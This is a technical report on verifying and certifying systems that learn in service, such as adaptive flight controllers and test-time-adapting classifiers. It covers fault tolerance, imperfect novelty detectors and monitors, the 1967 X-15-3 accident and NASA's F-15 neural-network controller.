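# Fault Avoidance and Fault Tolerance in Verifying Systems That Keep Learning: When Novelty Detection Is Imperfect

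## Four ways to deal with faults, and what changes when software learns in use

Most software in aircraft, cars and medical devices stops changing after release, but a few systems keep learning in service. A flight controller can re-estimate how an aircraft responds after damage to its wing or tail, and an image classifier can adjust to fog or a new camera. This online learning improves performance in conditions that nobody could train for beforehand. It also brings the risk of improper learning, in which the learning process itself makes the system's behaviour worse or unsafe.

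One defence is to control what the system learns from. A novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution detector, flags inputs unlike those the system was built or trained on, and a designer can keep flagged inputs out of the learning process. Verifying that the system never learns from an unfamiliar input would be enough only if the detector caught every such input and no other input could do damage. Because no detector catches them all, verification must show, roughly, that something finds and undoes wrong learning, that the system stays safe until then, and that false alarms do no harm of their own.

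Verification means checking that a system has the properties its specification requires. Validation means checking the specification itself, since a product can meet a bad specification. Certification is a regulator's finding, based on evidence the manufacturer submits, that a product meets its safety requirements.

### From fault to failure

The vocabulary comes from dependability engineering. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out definitions that had grown out of more than twenty years of committee work. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never reach the outside at all.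 (In machine learning "error" usually means the gap between a prediction and the truth. That gap is a "discrepancy" in what follows.)

In an invented example, an aircraft's controller stores an estimate of how strongly the nose responds to the elevator, the movable surface on the tail. The estimate, 2 degrees per second of pitch for each degree of elevator, is initially correct. When the pilot asks for 4 degrees per second, the controller divides by the estimate and moves the elevator 2 degrees. Twenty times a second, it also compares the predicted response with a sensor's reading and moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the value that reading implies. Then the sensor fails and reads zero whatever the aircraft does. A zero reading implies that the elevator has no effect, so each update cuts the estimate by a tenth. After seven updates, about a third of a second, the estimate has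 fallen by just over half. The controller now moves the elevator more than 4 degrees for the same request, and the aircraft pitches at over twice the rate the pilot wanted.

The sensor's failure is a fault for the controller that depends on it. Avižienis and colleagues describe how one component's failure appears to the next as an external fault. The false reading causes an error in the controller's state (the shrunken estimate), and the pilot notices the resulting failure as excessive pitching.

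Because the controller learns, the damage can outlast its cause. Suppose the sensor recovers while the aircraft is flying level. The shrunken estimate is now a dormant fault, because with no pitch demanded the controller divides zero by the wrong number and still gets zero. The next manoeuvre activates the fault. In this simple example, correct readings would bring the estimate back to 2 within a couple of seconds. Recovery is less certain in real controllers. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues at NASA pointed out in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that the models in modern controllers typically have dozens of parameters, often more than the system they control has degrees of freedom. Many different settings can then look locally optimal, and the settings the controller learns depend on its starting values.

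### The four means, applied to one bad sensor

Avižienis and colleagues group the ways of achieving dependability into four categories. One is fault prevention, which keeps faults from arising. In the example, a novelty detector sits between the sensor and the learning process and withholds readings that look wrong. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues aimed to do this for a learning network in an F-15 flight controller by diagnosing abnormal data correctly, then blocking or permitting it.

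Fault removal deals with existing faults. It starts with a failed check, continues with diagnosis and correction, and ends with a repeat of the check, because corrections can introduce faults too. Here a routine might compare the current estimate with the last one that passed inspection, find that it has halved, and restore the saved value of 2.

Fault tolerance means avoiding service failures even when a fault is present. A second sensor or a hard limit on elevator movement would help. The controller could also hand over to a fallback, a simpler behaviour or controller that takes over after an alarm. Here, the fallback would be a version of the controller that does not learn and keeps its estimate at 2. The aircraft would lose its ability to adjust to damage but stay controllable. This is an example of graceful degradation, which means giving up functions in a planned order while keeping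 the essential ones safe.

Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what they will cause. Here, that means estimating how often such sensors freeze, what share of the freezes the detector misses, and how far the aircraft pitches before anything intervenes.

The 2004 taxonomy groups fault prevention and removal as "fault avoidance", but this report uses the phrase for prevention alone, which means keeping a system from learning something wrong. The taxonomy also treats an automatic return to a saved state as tolerance, and reserves removal for repairs that involve an outside agent. This report counts undoing a wrong update as removal, whether the system or an outside agent does it.

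Avižienis and colleagues argue that none of the four methods can be perfected, so choosing the best one and relying on it alone won't work. Rules of good construction let some faults through, removal misses some of those and adds others, and tolerance mechanisms themselves need checking. They measure a mechanism by its coverage, the probability that it works given that a fault of the relevant kind has occurred. Coverage falls short either because the mechanism contains a fault of its own or because its designers assumed faults unlike the ones that actually happen. The second reason is more troublesome for a novelty detector. One built to catch wild readings would miss a sensor frozen at zero, since a healthy sensor also reports zero in level flight.

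### Frozen software and software that keeps learning

All of this applies to any computer system, but online learning changes how much a test before release can prove. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024 by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Manufacturers of learned AI can still collect data in service and train a better version, but each new version goes through safety assurance before anyone flies it. For learning AI, the FAA concludes, "it is not possible to qualify each version", so assurance has to address the learning itself, which the agency regards as a research topic. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), by Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues from the aerospace, rail and car industries, makes the same distinction and analyzes only learning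 that finishes before the system enters service.

Jacklin and colleagues noted that DO-178B, the airborne software standard of their day, required software to behave in the field as it had in testing. A controller that has learned from a month of flying is no longer the one the test team examined. In *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004) argued that traditional testing and proving cannot certify systems that learn online, because those methods rest on assumptions that such systems do not meet.

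Jacklin and colleagues themselves report a decent objection to this. Adaptive software is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing given the same inputs and starting state, so in principle a tester can examine the learning rule once and for all. Jacklin and colleagues accept this, but say that someone still needs to prove that learning settles on an answer, does so repeatably and quickly enough (within a few seconds, for an aircraft), and stays stable on the way. The same starting state is also hard to reproduce, since a crew may reboot the system or switch adaptation on in mid-flight. So even a repeatable test does not represent the many histories a system may go through.

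Freezing the software has its own drawback, because the world it operates in keeps changing. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue that conventional safety engineering depends on a well-defined operating context, behaviour predictable enough to test, and a responsible human who can take over, and that AI systems undermine all of these. Most of their argument also applies to frozen systems. Self-learning adds uncertainty about how behaviour will develop over time.

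Image classifiers show how large the effects can be in both directions. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) studies classifiers that update themselves on each incoming batch of images, training on their own predictions because they have no correct labels. In one test, the team chose four kinds of image that the original model handled badly and cycled through them twenty times.

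| Model | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, twentieth round |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen original | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| ROID (adapting) | 46.0% | 46.2% |
| ETA (adapting) | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| PALM (adapting) | 13.9% | 1.4% |

ETA led the frozen model by nearly nine points after the first round but by less than two after the twentieth, so a trial that stopped after the first round would have overstated its lasting advantage. But on a different set, made up of badly corrupted images, the frozen model's accuracy was 3% and ETA's reached 36% by the last round, so not adapting can be much worse.

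The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) attributes such declines to error accumulation: early updates on noisy data go slightly wrong, and later updates build on them. But *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports that none of three adapting methods collapsed over 256 batches of corrupted images with no reset. One of them, TENT, improved from 74.4% to 76.4% when the same kind of noise returned. A learning system can pass a stability test because the test ended too early, though, and 256 batches is short compared with the runs of as many as 110,000 over which Lim and colleagues tracked accuracy.

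### Misses, false alarms and the response to an alarm

A monitor is any component that watches a system in service and raises alarms, such as a novelty detector. A false negative, or miss, occurs when a monitor raises no alarm although something dangerous is happening. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when it raises an alarm although nothing dangerous is happening.

When the novelty detector misses a fault, the evidence for safety has to come from fault removal and fault tolerance. Suppose the detector misses the frozen sensor, a routine check of the estimate runs once a second, and the elevator cannot move beyond 10 degrees. The elevator reaches that stop after sixteen updates, before the check has run. A certifier would need evidence that the aircraft and the people in it can survive pitching at 20 degrees per second until the check restores the old estimate, or else a tighter limit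 on the elevator. The detector's error rate affects how often this happens, but not whether the aircraft survives it.

A correct alarm can also lead to the wrong response. If the sensor is healthy but the elevator has come off its linkage, the readings are the same as with a faulty sensor, because the controller commands a movement and the nose does not respond. This time an estimate near zero is correct, and blocking the learning leaves the controller relying on a surface that no longer works. The F-15 network that Liu and colleagues examined had the same ambiguity, because it learned from discrepancies that either a damaged control surface or a failing sensor could cause. Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input could not tell these two causes apart.

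Whether false alarms matter depends on what they trigger. Lim and colleagues built a monitor that returns part of a classifier to its original weights when its predictions concentrate in a few classes. When they lowered the alarm threshold, false resets became more frequent, but accuracy rose. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, found much worse consequences in forecasting. They attached a small online learner to frozen forecasting models and monitored the learner's own discrepancies on series such as weather and electricity use. They modelled the monitor on a statistical test that has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm if its assumptions hold. The monitor raised alarms in all 135 runs on uncorrupted data.

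Part of the reason was that consecutive forecasts overlapped. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the values used to score them, and the test assumes scores without that kind of dependence. In a simulation with nothing wrong, the overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59.

One response to the alarms then did harm. It erased the learner's record of how certain its estimates were, which makes this type of learner follow new data more closely. Forecasts ran out of control in 60 of 450 runs with this reset and in 1 without it; most of the runs included deliberately corrupted feedback. In those runs the learner saw the true outcome at once, which no deployed forecaster can. With realistic delays, forecasts ran out of control in 2 runs with the reset and 3 without it, although the reset still made forecasts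 less accurate on uncorrupted weather data. The two studies' results may differ because the classifier returned to a state its developers had already tested, while the reset left the forecaster to adapt to whatever data came next.

Han and colleagues also found that learning can keep a monitor from detecting a change. When they introduced a lasting change into the data, the learner adapted to it, and the discrepancies that should have revealed the change shrank. Within 960 steps, a detector monitoring the frozen model's discrepancies raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, while the same detector raised none when monitoring the adapting model's. Something similar happens in the aircraft's controller. Once the elevator is against its stop, the estimate keeps falling and the predicted response falls with it, so within a few seconds the prediction matches the dead sensor's reading of no motion. A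 frozen copy of the controller, with its estimate still at 2, would keep predicting 20 degrees per second, which would not match the sensor's reading.

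## The X-15-3 accident of 1967 and its adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. After a B-52 bomber dropped it at about 45,000 feet, it could climb out of the atmosphere and glide home. Of the three X-15s, only the X-15-3 had a controller that adjusted itself in flight, the MH-96 from Minneapolis Honeywell. On 15 November 1967, on its 65th flight, the X-15-3 broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), no other aerospace accident had killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

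### How the MH-96 set its gains

The MH-96 adjusted one number, the gain, for each axis of rotation (pitch, roll and yaw). In pitch and roll, the pilot's stick set a desired rate of rotation, gyroscopes measured the actual rate, and the controller multiplied the difference by the gain to determine how far to move the tail surfaces. At a gain of 0.5, for example, a shortfall of 4 degrees per second would move the tail by 2 degrees.

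The right gain depends on dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air, which ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot on X-15 flights. The controller needs a high gain in thin air, where the tail has little to push against, but the same gain makes the tail overcorrect in dense air. Because the tail takes time to move, each correction comes late and pushes the aircraft past its target again. Above a critical gain, these swings grow instead of dying away.

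The MH-96 found the critical gain by creeping up on it. As NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains, a circuit called the gain changer raised the gain until the control loop began a small, steady oscillation, or limit cycle. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), reconstructed the rule as

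*y* = |filtered controller output| − threshold

where the filter passes only the frequencies at which instability was likely. When *y* is positive the gain falls, and when it is negative the gain rises. The method needed no measurement of speed or altitude, and the designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

The gain changer was a monitor built into the adaptation, and it made both kinds of mistake. Electrical noise, turbulence, structural vibration and the pilot's stick movements could all resemble a limit cycle, and these false alarms lowered the gain when it should have stayed high. NASA found that this usually did not matter. Above the atmosphere, though, the control system also switched on the small rocket thrusters, which turn the aircraft where the tail is useless, according to the gain. During development, a sharp stick movement could lower the gain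 enough to switch them off. The engineers responded by filtering out the pilot's slow, large movements and changing the switching rule.

Misses were more dangerous. Slack in the linkages between the controller and the tail could absorb a small oscillation, so the gain could stay at its maximum as the aircraft descended from high altitude into thicker air. Large commands caused a different kind of miss by pushing the electronics to their limits. This masked the small, fast signal that the gain changer needed, so the gain rose past its critical value. The oscillation then grew until the actuators were moving the tail as fast as they could, and from there it sustained itself. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, an oscillation in pitch could use up all the movement available for roll, which briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

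A weak signal could mean that the gain had room to rise, or that the oscillation was not getting through. The gain changer raised the gain in both cases.

### The flight

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, set out the flight second by second. These are the main events, in minutes and seconds after launch:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | A motor in a wingtip experiment starts arcing, and noise spreads through the aircraft's electrical system |
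| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights |
| 1:33 | Adams begins a planned rocking of the wings, banks too far, and the nose starts to drift right |
| 2:21 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers, the functions that oppose unwanted rotation |
| 2:44 | The aircraft passes its highest point, above 260,000 feet |
| 2:58 | Adams takes direct control of the thrusters with a separate stick on the left |
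| 3:46 | The electrical noise stops |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin upside down, in a 45-degree dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle, driving the tail back and forth at its maximum speed of 26 degrees per second |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The experiment had flown on the X-15 before, but only at lower altitudes. Its high-voltage motor arced in thin air, and nobody had tested it for those conditions. Barshi and colleagues say that Adams had no reliable control while the noise lasted, and that the thrusters worked only intermittently during the wing-rocking. A false alarm in the gain changer is a likely reason. The 1971 report includes a recording in which electrical noise lowered the gains so far that the pilot switched from the automatic thrusters to the manual ones.

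Adams had also switched his main attitude instrument to a mode that pilots used only occasionally. Barshi and colleagues found that his later inputs fitted the normal mode, and he did not correct the drift. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* recounts that the original accident board suspected vertigo. The NASA team found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments.

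The ground controllers also had warnings. Their data had become erratic, the altitude and speed readings disagreed with radar, and Adams had reported the malfunction lights and the loss of the dampers. The *X-15 Operations Flight Report* (1967) records that the dampers came back after a reset. The controllers continued the mission and told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin.

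### The backups, and the time to use them

The simplest backup was to disengage the MH-96. Adams should have done this when he took the left-hand stick, but the evidence suggests that he forgot. Barshi and colleagues conclude that disengaging it then would probably have prevented the limit cycle that began 92 seconds later.

That does not mean the aircraft would have survived. NASA's engineers had made the MH-96 highly redundant because they thought a pilot was unlikely to return from high altitude without its damping. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reported that with the dampers off the aircraft was lightly damped in every axis and uncontrollable under some conditions. Removing the lower part of the tail fin later made the aircraft easier to fly undamped, but it was still hard to control with the controller off.

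The fixed-gain mode was a better candidate. The MH-96 always ran fixed-gain channels alongside the adaptive ones, so they also set a minimum gain. The designers chose fixed gains high enough for satisfactory handling in an emergency but below the critical gain at high dynamic pressure. The pilot could select the mode separately for each axis. When Neil Armstrong felt a limit cycle in yaw on the MH-96's first flight, in December 1961, he selected fixed gain and the oscillation stopped.

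Armstrong had a stable aircraft and time to think, but Adams had 17 seconds between the start of the limit cycle and the break-up, while upside down in a dive at more than four times the speed of sound. He would have had to work out that the controller was causing the motion, find the switches and then recover from the dive. The MH-96 had automatic monitors that could disengage it, but they checked for failed components such as a broken amplifier. In the dive, the gain changer could fail to lower the gain even when every component was working.

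### Two reconstructions

Dydek and colleagues looked for conditions sufficient to cause the crash. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and an outer control loop that steered back towards the planned flight path in place of the pilot. Without a fault, the simulated aircraft generally stayed close to that path, with errors within 1% of its maximum altitude and 3% of its maximum speed. They then modelled the electrical disturbance as a permanent 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the flight.

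The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its path near the peak and went into a spinning dive. Unlike the real aircraft, it did not rock its wings excessively or recover from the spin. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) shows oscillations between 250 and 275 seconds that kept the gain changer from correcting the gain. But according to the 2008 paper, the dive begins between 250 and 300 seconds and the model probably stops being accurate soon afterward, so the simulation is least reliable during the period most relevant to the MH-96's final failure.

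The team then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which adds an adaptive correction to a conventional controller designed at ten points along the planned flight. The correction is meant to make the damaged aircraft respond as the healthy one would. When a control surface saturates, meaning it has reached its stop and cannot move as commanded, the new controller calculates how much of the difference between the desired and actual response comes from saturation and adapts only to the rest. If the aircraft lags by 5 degrees per second and saturation accounts for 3 of them, the controller adapts to the remaining 2. A separate rule keeps the learned values within a preset bound.

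The same 80% fault effectively limited the right-hand surface to 6 degrees of movement either way instead of 30, but the new controller still completed the flight with performance close to that of the undamaged aircraft. Dydek and colleagues concluded that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. The test covered one flight path with one fault, which is far too little to support that conclusion. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, more cautiously say that the interplay between aircraft and controller might have led to the crash.

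The MIT team had relied on a published account of the flight, while NASA's reanalysis used telemetry that included a history of the MH-96's gains. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) combined reconstructed flight data with simulation and mathematical analysis of the controller, including describing-function analysis. This method replaces a nonlinear part, such as an actuator with a maximum speed, with a gain that depends on the size of the oscillation. An engineer can then calculate the conditions under which a loop will keep oscillating. Orr told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found this case.

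The two accounts disagree most about how the aircraft got into trouble. In the MIT simulation, a damaged surface and an inadequate controller are enough to cause it. In NASA's account, the disturbance was temporary noise from arcing, which ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. By then the aircraft was already badly off its heading, and NASA attributes the trouble to unreliable controls, a confusing display, a heavy workload and a ground team that gave no warning. NASA's account fits the recorded flight better, since a permanently weakened tail surface would not have recovered when the arcing stopped.

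However, NASA's team does not clear the MH-96. Engineers knew that the system tended to oscillate near maximum gain and had considered this harmless on its own. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from the oscillating tail destroyed the aircraft. The 1971 report gives a slightly different explanation, in which saturation removed the damping, so the violent motions left over from the spin continued until the structure failed. If that is right, switching the controller off would not have been enough, because something still had to damp those motions.

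### What a proof would have covered, and what needed a fallback

A proof shows that the redesigned controller's adaptation remains stable when a control surface loses effectiveness or reaches its stop. This is fault avoidance, and it would have addressed part of the MH-96's problem, because its gain changer could not account for saturation.

Even this match is incomplete, because the proof covers limits on how far a surface can move, whereas during the limit cycle in the dive the tail was moving at its maximum speed. The proof also assumes that the aircraft's motion is measured correctly and that the aircraft stays near a planned path. On Adams's flight, noise disturbed the electronics for almost three minutes, and the limit cycle began just after three turns of a spin. Engineers can monitor a proof's conditions during flight, but an alarm helps only if there is a safe alternative to switch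 to.

An automatic switch to the fixed gains could have worked without identifying why the gain was wrong. A simple sign could have triggered it, such as the tail reversing direction at full speed for a whole second, which would have left about 16 seconds. The designers would still have had to show that the fixed gains could stop an oscillation already at full strength, damp the remaining motion and leave enough height to pull out of the dive. They could not have assumed this, since Tremant found that the X-15s with fixed gains also had a limit cycle at high dynamic pressure, mainly in roll.

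Barshi and colleagues judge that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if the ground team had abandoned the mission when the malfunctions appeared. Adams reported losing the dampers more than two minutes before the limit cycle began. Giving up the experiments to concentrate on getting home would have been graceful degradation, and it would not have required anyone to diagnose the MH-96.

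NASA later returned to adaptive control for its Space Launch System rocket, adding an adaptive part to a fixed-gain controller. The adaptive part makes the controller respond more strongly when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude, and less strongly when there is unwanted oscillation. In 2013, NASA tested the design on an F/A-18 aircraft over more than 100 simulated launch trajectories.

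## Filtering what the F-15 flight controller learns from

The MH-96 adjusted three gains by a fixed rule. By the early 2000s NASA was developing the far more flexible Intelligent Flight Control System, which put a neural network that learned in flight into the controller of a modified F-15 fighter. NASA wanted the aircraft to stay controllable after an accident such as the loss of part of a wing surface. Researchers at West Virginia University tried to make this learning safe by checking the data before the network learned from them.

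A flight controller relies on stability and control derivatives, which measure how strongly an aircraft responds to changes such as a movement of the elevator. In the first version of NASA's system, engineers trained a baseline network on the ground to supply the derivatives for a healthy aircraft, then froze it. Another component estimated the derivatives in flight from how the aircraft responded. The learning network stored the differences between the two sets of values. If the baseline value was 10 and the flight estimate was 7.5, for example, the network would learn a correction of −2.5 for those flight conditions.

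The learning network was a Dynamic Cell Structure, a set of linked cells that each represent a region of the data. During flight, each new data point moves the nearest cell and its neighbours closer to it, and the network adds cells where its fit is poor.

Liu and colleagues proposed novelty detectors for this network's inputs and outputs, a monitor for the learning process, and a safety check to keep dangerous adjustments from reaching the controller.

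### The smallest sphere around normal flight

An ordinary classifier needs examples of every class it must distinguish, but nobody has a representative set of F-15 failures. The West Virginia team therefore used Support Vector Data Description (SVDD), which needs only normal data. The survey *One-Class Classification* (2021) credits SVDD to Tax and colleagues. SVDD finds the smallest sphere that contains the normal data and treats anything outside it as novel.

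Let the normal data be the points *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and let the sphere have centre *a* and radius *R*. The task is to make *R*² as small as possible while keeping ‖*x*ᵢ − *a*‖² ≤ *R*² for every point. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives each of these conditions a weight αᵢ, which cannot be negative, and combines everything into one expression:

*L* = *R*² − Σᵢ αᵢ (*R*² − ‖*x*ᵢ − *a*‖²)

At the solution, the derivatives of *L* with respect to *R* and *a* are zero. The first condition gives Σᵢ αᵢ = 1 and the second gives *a* = Σᵢ αᵢ*x*ᵢ, so the centre is a weighted average of the data. Putting both back into *L* leaves an expression that contains only the weights and the products of pairs of points:

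*L* = Σᵢ αᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ (*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ)

A computer finds the weights that maximise this. Most are zero. The few nonzero weights belong to points on the sphere's surface, and these points determine the sphere. The detector accepts a new point *z* if ‖*z* − *a*‖² ≤ *R*².

A plain sphere often fits the data poorly. *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection* (2017) describes how it can enclose a lot of space that holds hardly any data. Suppose normal flight produced only two readings, 0 and 4. Each gets a weight of ½, so the centre is 2 and the radius is 2. A reading of 2 then counts as completely normal, although the aircraft never produced anything like it.

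The remedy is to replace each product of two points with a kernel, a function that measures how similar they are. This amounts to drawing the sphere in a different space, where it corresponds to a closer-fitting outline around the original data. Liu and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel, *K*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/*s*²). It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width *s*. The detector now accepts *z* if

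1 − 2 Σᵢ αᵢ*K*(*z*, *x*ᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) ≤ *R*²

The left-hand side is the squared distance from the new centre. For the two readings in the example, it takes these values:

| Reading | Squared distance, *s* = 1 | Squared distance, *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 (the normal data, which set *R*²) | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 0.53 |

With the narrow kernel, the detector rejects the reading of 2, but it also rejects 0.5, which is probably harmless. With the wide kernel, it accepts both.

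The designer can also move the threshold. With the narrow kernel, raising it from 0.50 to 0.80 admits everything within about 0.6 of a normal reading, so the reading of 0.5 no longer causes a false alarm. Raising it to 1.2 also admits the reading of 5, and at 1.5 the detector accepts everything. Liu and colleagues describe the threshold as the furthest distance from the centre the system can tolerate. They give no formula for it and say it needs enough testing in each application.

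Their 2004 derivation requires every normal point to lie inside the sphere, so one corrupt recording in the normal data would stretch the boundary. *Graph-Embedded Subspace Support Vector Data Description* (2021) gives a more general version that minimises *R*² + *C* Σᵢ ξᵢ, where ξᵢ is the amount by which point *i* may exceed the limit and *C* sets the penalty for exceeding it. A low *C* leaves more of the normal data outside and shrinks the sphere, causing more false alarms and fewer misses.

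The computation needed to fit the sphere grows with the cube of the number of points, *n*. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, split the problem into parts and combined the results, which cut the growth to *n*^(3/2) log *n*. For 800 points, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the work from about 500 million steps to about 200,000. A newer variant, Deep SVDD, replaces the hand-picked kernel with a neural network that learns to map the data into a small sphere (*Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification*, 2026).

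### Checking that the learning settles

The second check tracks the learning, using ideas from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. His direct method involves finding a quantity *V* that is zero at the state where a system should come to rest, positive everywhere else nearby, and never increasing as the system moves. If such a quantity exists, a system that starts close to the resting state stays close to it. If *V* always decreases away from the resting state, the system also approaches that state. For a pendulum with friction, *V* can be the energy.

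In a simple example, one cell of the network stores the value 8, but the correct value according to the data is 0. Each learning cycle moves the cell halfway to the correct value. The square of the gap, *V*, falls from 64 to 16, 4 and 1, and would shrink in the same way from any starting value. This amounts to a proof that learning converges, provided the correct value does not change. If a control surface jams and the correct value jumps to 20, *V* jumps too.

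In *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, Yerramalla (2005) proved convergence for constant data and used monitors during flight for varying data. The monitors calculate four quantities similar to *V* by comparing distances within the network with distances in the data. Each quantity responds to a different aspect of the learning rule, and an engineer can follow four graphs instead of several dozen. A spike means that the network no longer fits its data, and a return to zero means that it fits them again. Liu and colleagues suggested using proofs to identify safe flight conditions, where the monitors could be turned off to save computing power.

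Jacklin and colleagues pointed out that Lyapunov's theory can show that the errors are bounded without giving the size of the bound or the time needed to reach it, both of which a certifier would want. Yerramalla worked on the question of time, with a method that uses the size of a disturbance to predict how many learning cycles the network needs to become stable again. In the example, a gap of 8 takes four cycles to shrink to 0.5.

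### Estimating how far to trust the output

Two other tools estimate how reliable the network's outputs are. Liu's validity index uses statistics that the system collects as the network adapts to attach a measure of confidence to each output. In Liu's experiments, it identified regions where the network fitted poorly because it had seen little data or had not learned enough.

Gupta and Schumann introduced NASA's Confidence Tool in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*. The tool puts an error bar around the network's output. It uses Bayesian statistics, which treat the network's weights as uncertain, with a probability distribution that depends on the data so far. Uncertainty about the weights carries through to the output. For example, if the output is a weight times an input of 3, and the weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the output has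 a standard deviation of 0.3, and its 95% interval extends about 0.6 either side of the estimate.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tried the tool in a simulator on the project's second-generation network, which had a different design. The aircraft was at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound when a canard, a small control surface ahead of the wing, failed. At about the same time, the pilot moved the stick sharply one way and then the other. Without those movements, the data would have held much less evidence of the failure. The interval was narrow before the failure, widened considerably after it, and narrowed again as the network learned.

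According to Jacklin and colleagues, the tool needs only two tuning parameters, and its output can be used as a signal to stop and restart learning. With modification, it could also guarantee a maximum network error for certification. However, it cannot distinguish the best overall solution from one that is only better than nearby solutions.

The stability monitors and the confidence measures both test whether the learning is consistent, but a sensor frozen at zero sends very consistent data. The network would settle on the wrong answer while the stability functions fell towards zero and the error bars narrowed. Of these checks, only the novelty detector compares the data with healthy flight.

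### Two simulated failures

Liu and colleagues tested the novelty detector and the stability monitors in an F-15 simulator. They fitted the sphere to 800 data points from 40 seconds of normal flight, sampled at 20 frames a second. Each point combined four sensor readings, including speed, angle of attack and altitude, with three discrepancies in the derivatives. They then simulated two failures in separate runs of about 10 seconds, or 200 frames, introducing each at frame 100.

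| | Left stabilator stuck at +3 degrees | Half of right aileron missing |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty after frame 100 | Clear rise | Larger rise, with points further outside the boundary |
| Stability monitors | Spike at frame 100 | Spike at frame 100 |
| Return towards zero | Within about 50 frames (2.5 seconds) | Slower |

(The stabilator is the movable tail surface that controls pitch, and the ailerons are the surfaces on the wings that control roll.)

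Liu and colleagues concluded that their techniques had separated faulty behaviour from normal events in real time. The techniques did so in these two runs, but two runs give almost no information about error rates. A detector that missed three-quarters of all failures would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of catching both. Both failures were also sudden, and the milder one produced the weaker signal. If a surface stuck closer to its normal position, or lost a tenth of its area, the data would presumably be closer to the boundary, and a mild enough failure would leave the data inside it.

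The evidence on false alarms is just as limited. The two runs contained about 200 frames before the failures. Even if the detector raised no false alarms in those frames, and the frames were independent (consecutive frames of one flight are not), the 95% upper confidence limit on the false alarm rate would be about 1.5% per frame. At 20 frames a second, that would be roughly 1,000 false alarms an hour.

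Another weakness is that the recording covers only 40 seconds of normal flight. Since altitude and speed are among the seven numbers, a healthy F-15 that climbs well above the recorded altitudes produces novel data. To avoid such false alarms, the designers would need normal data from the whole range of flight, including manoeuvres and rough air.

There is a neat way of writing down what a test like this establishes. Mili and colleagues, including Cukic and Liu from the West Virginia team, had been developing a framework for reasoning about systems that learn online. Sheldon and Mili (2004), in *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods*, proposed expressing the result of any verification method in the same form:

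*P*(*S* meets *R* | *A*) = *p*

This is the probability *p* that the system *S* meets the specification *R*, given that the assumption *A* holds. For the novelty detector, *R* might be "raises an alarm for every control surface failure", and *A* would include "the simulated failures are representative of real ones". The simulation might justify a high *p*, but only under a doubtful *A*. If *p* is 0.99 and *A* has an even chance of holding, the evidence supports an overall probability of only about 0.5, plus the probability that *A* is false and the detector works anyway.

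Writing results this way also shows that a second monitor helps less if it tends to miss the same failures as the first. Sheldon and Mili's rule for multiplying the probabilities that a system meets two specifications is valid only if the two events are independent, and the same condition applies to misses. If the novelty detector and the stability monitor each miss 10% of failures independently, both will miss 1% of failures, but if they miss the same ones, the figure remains 10%. The simulation suggests some overlap, since the stuck stabilator produced both the smaller rise in novelty and the shorter disturbance in the stability monitors.

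Sheldon and Mili assign fault tolerance a probability of 1 of avoiding failure, but only if the code that detects errors and recovers from them is itself free of faults.

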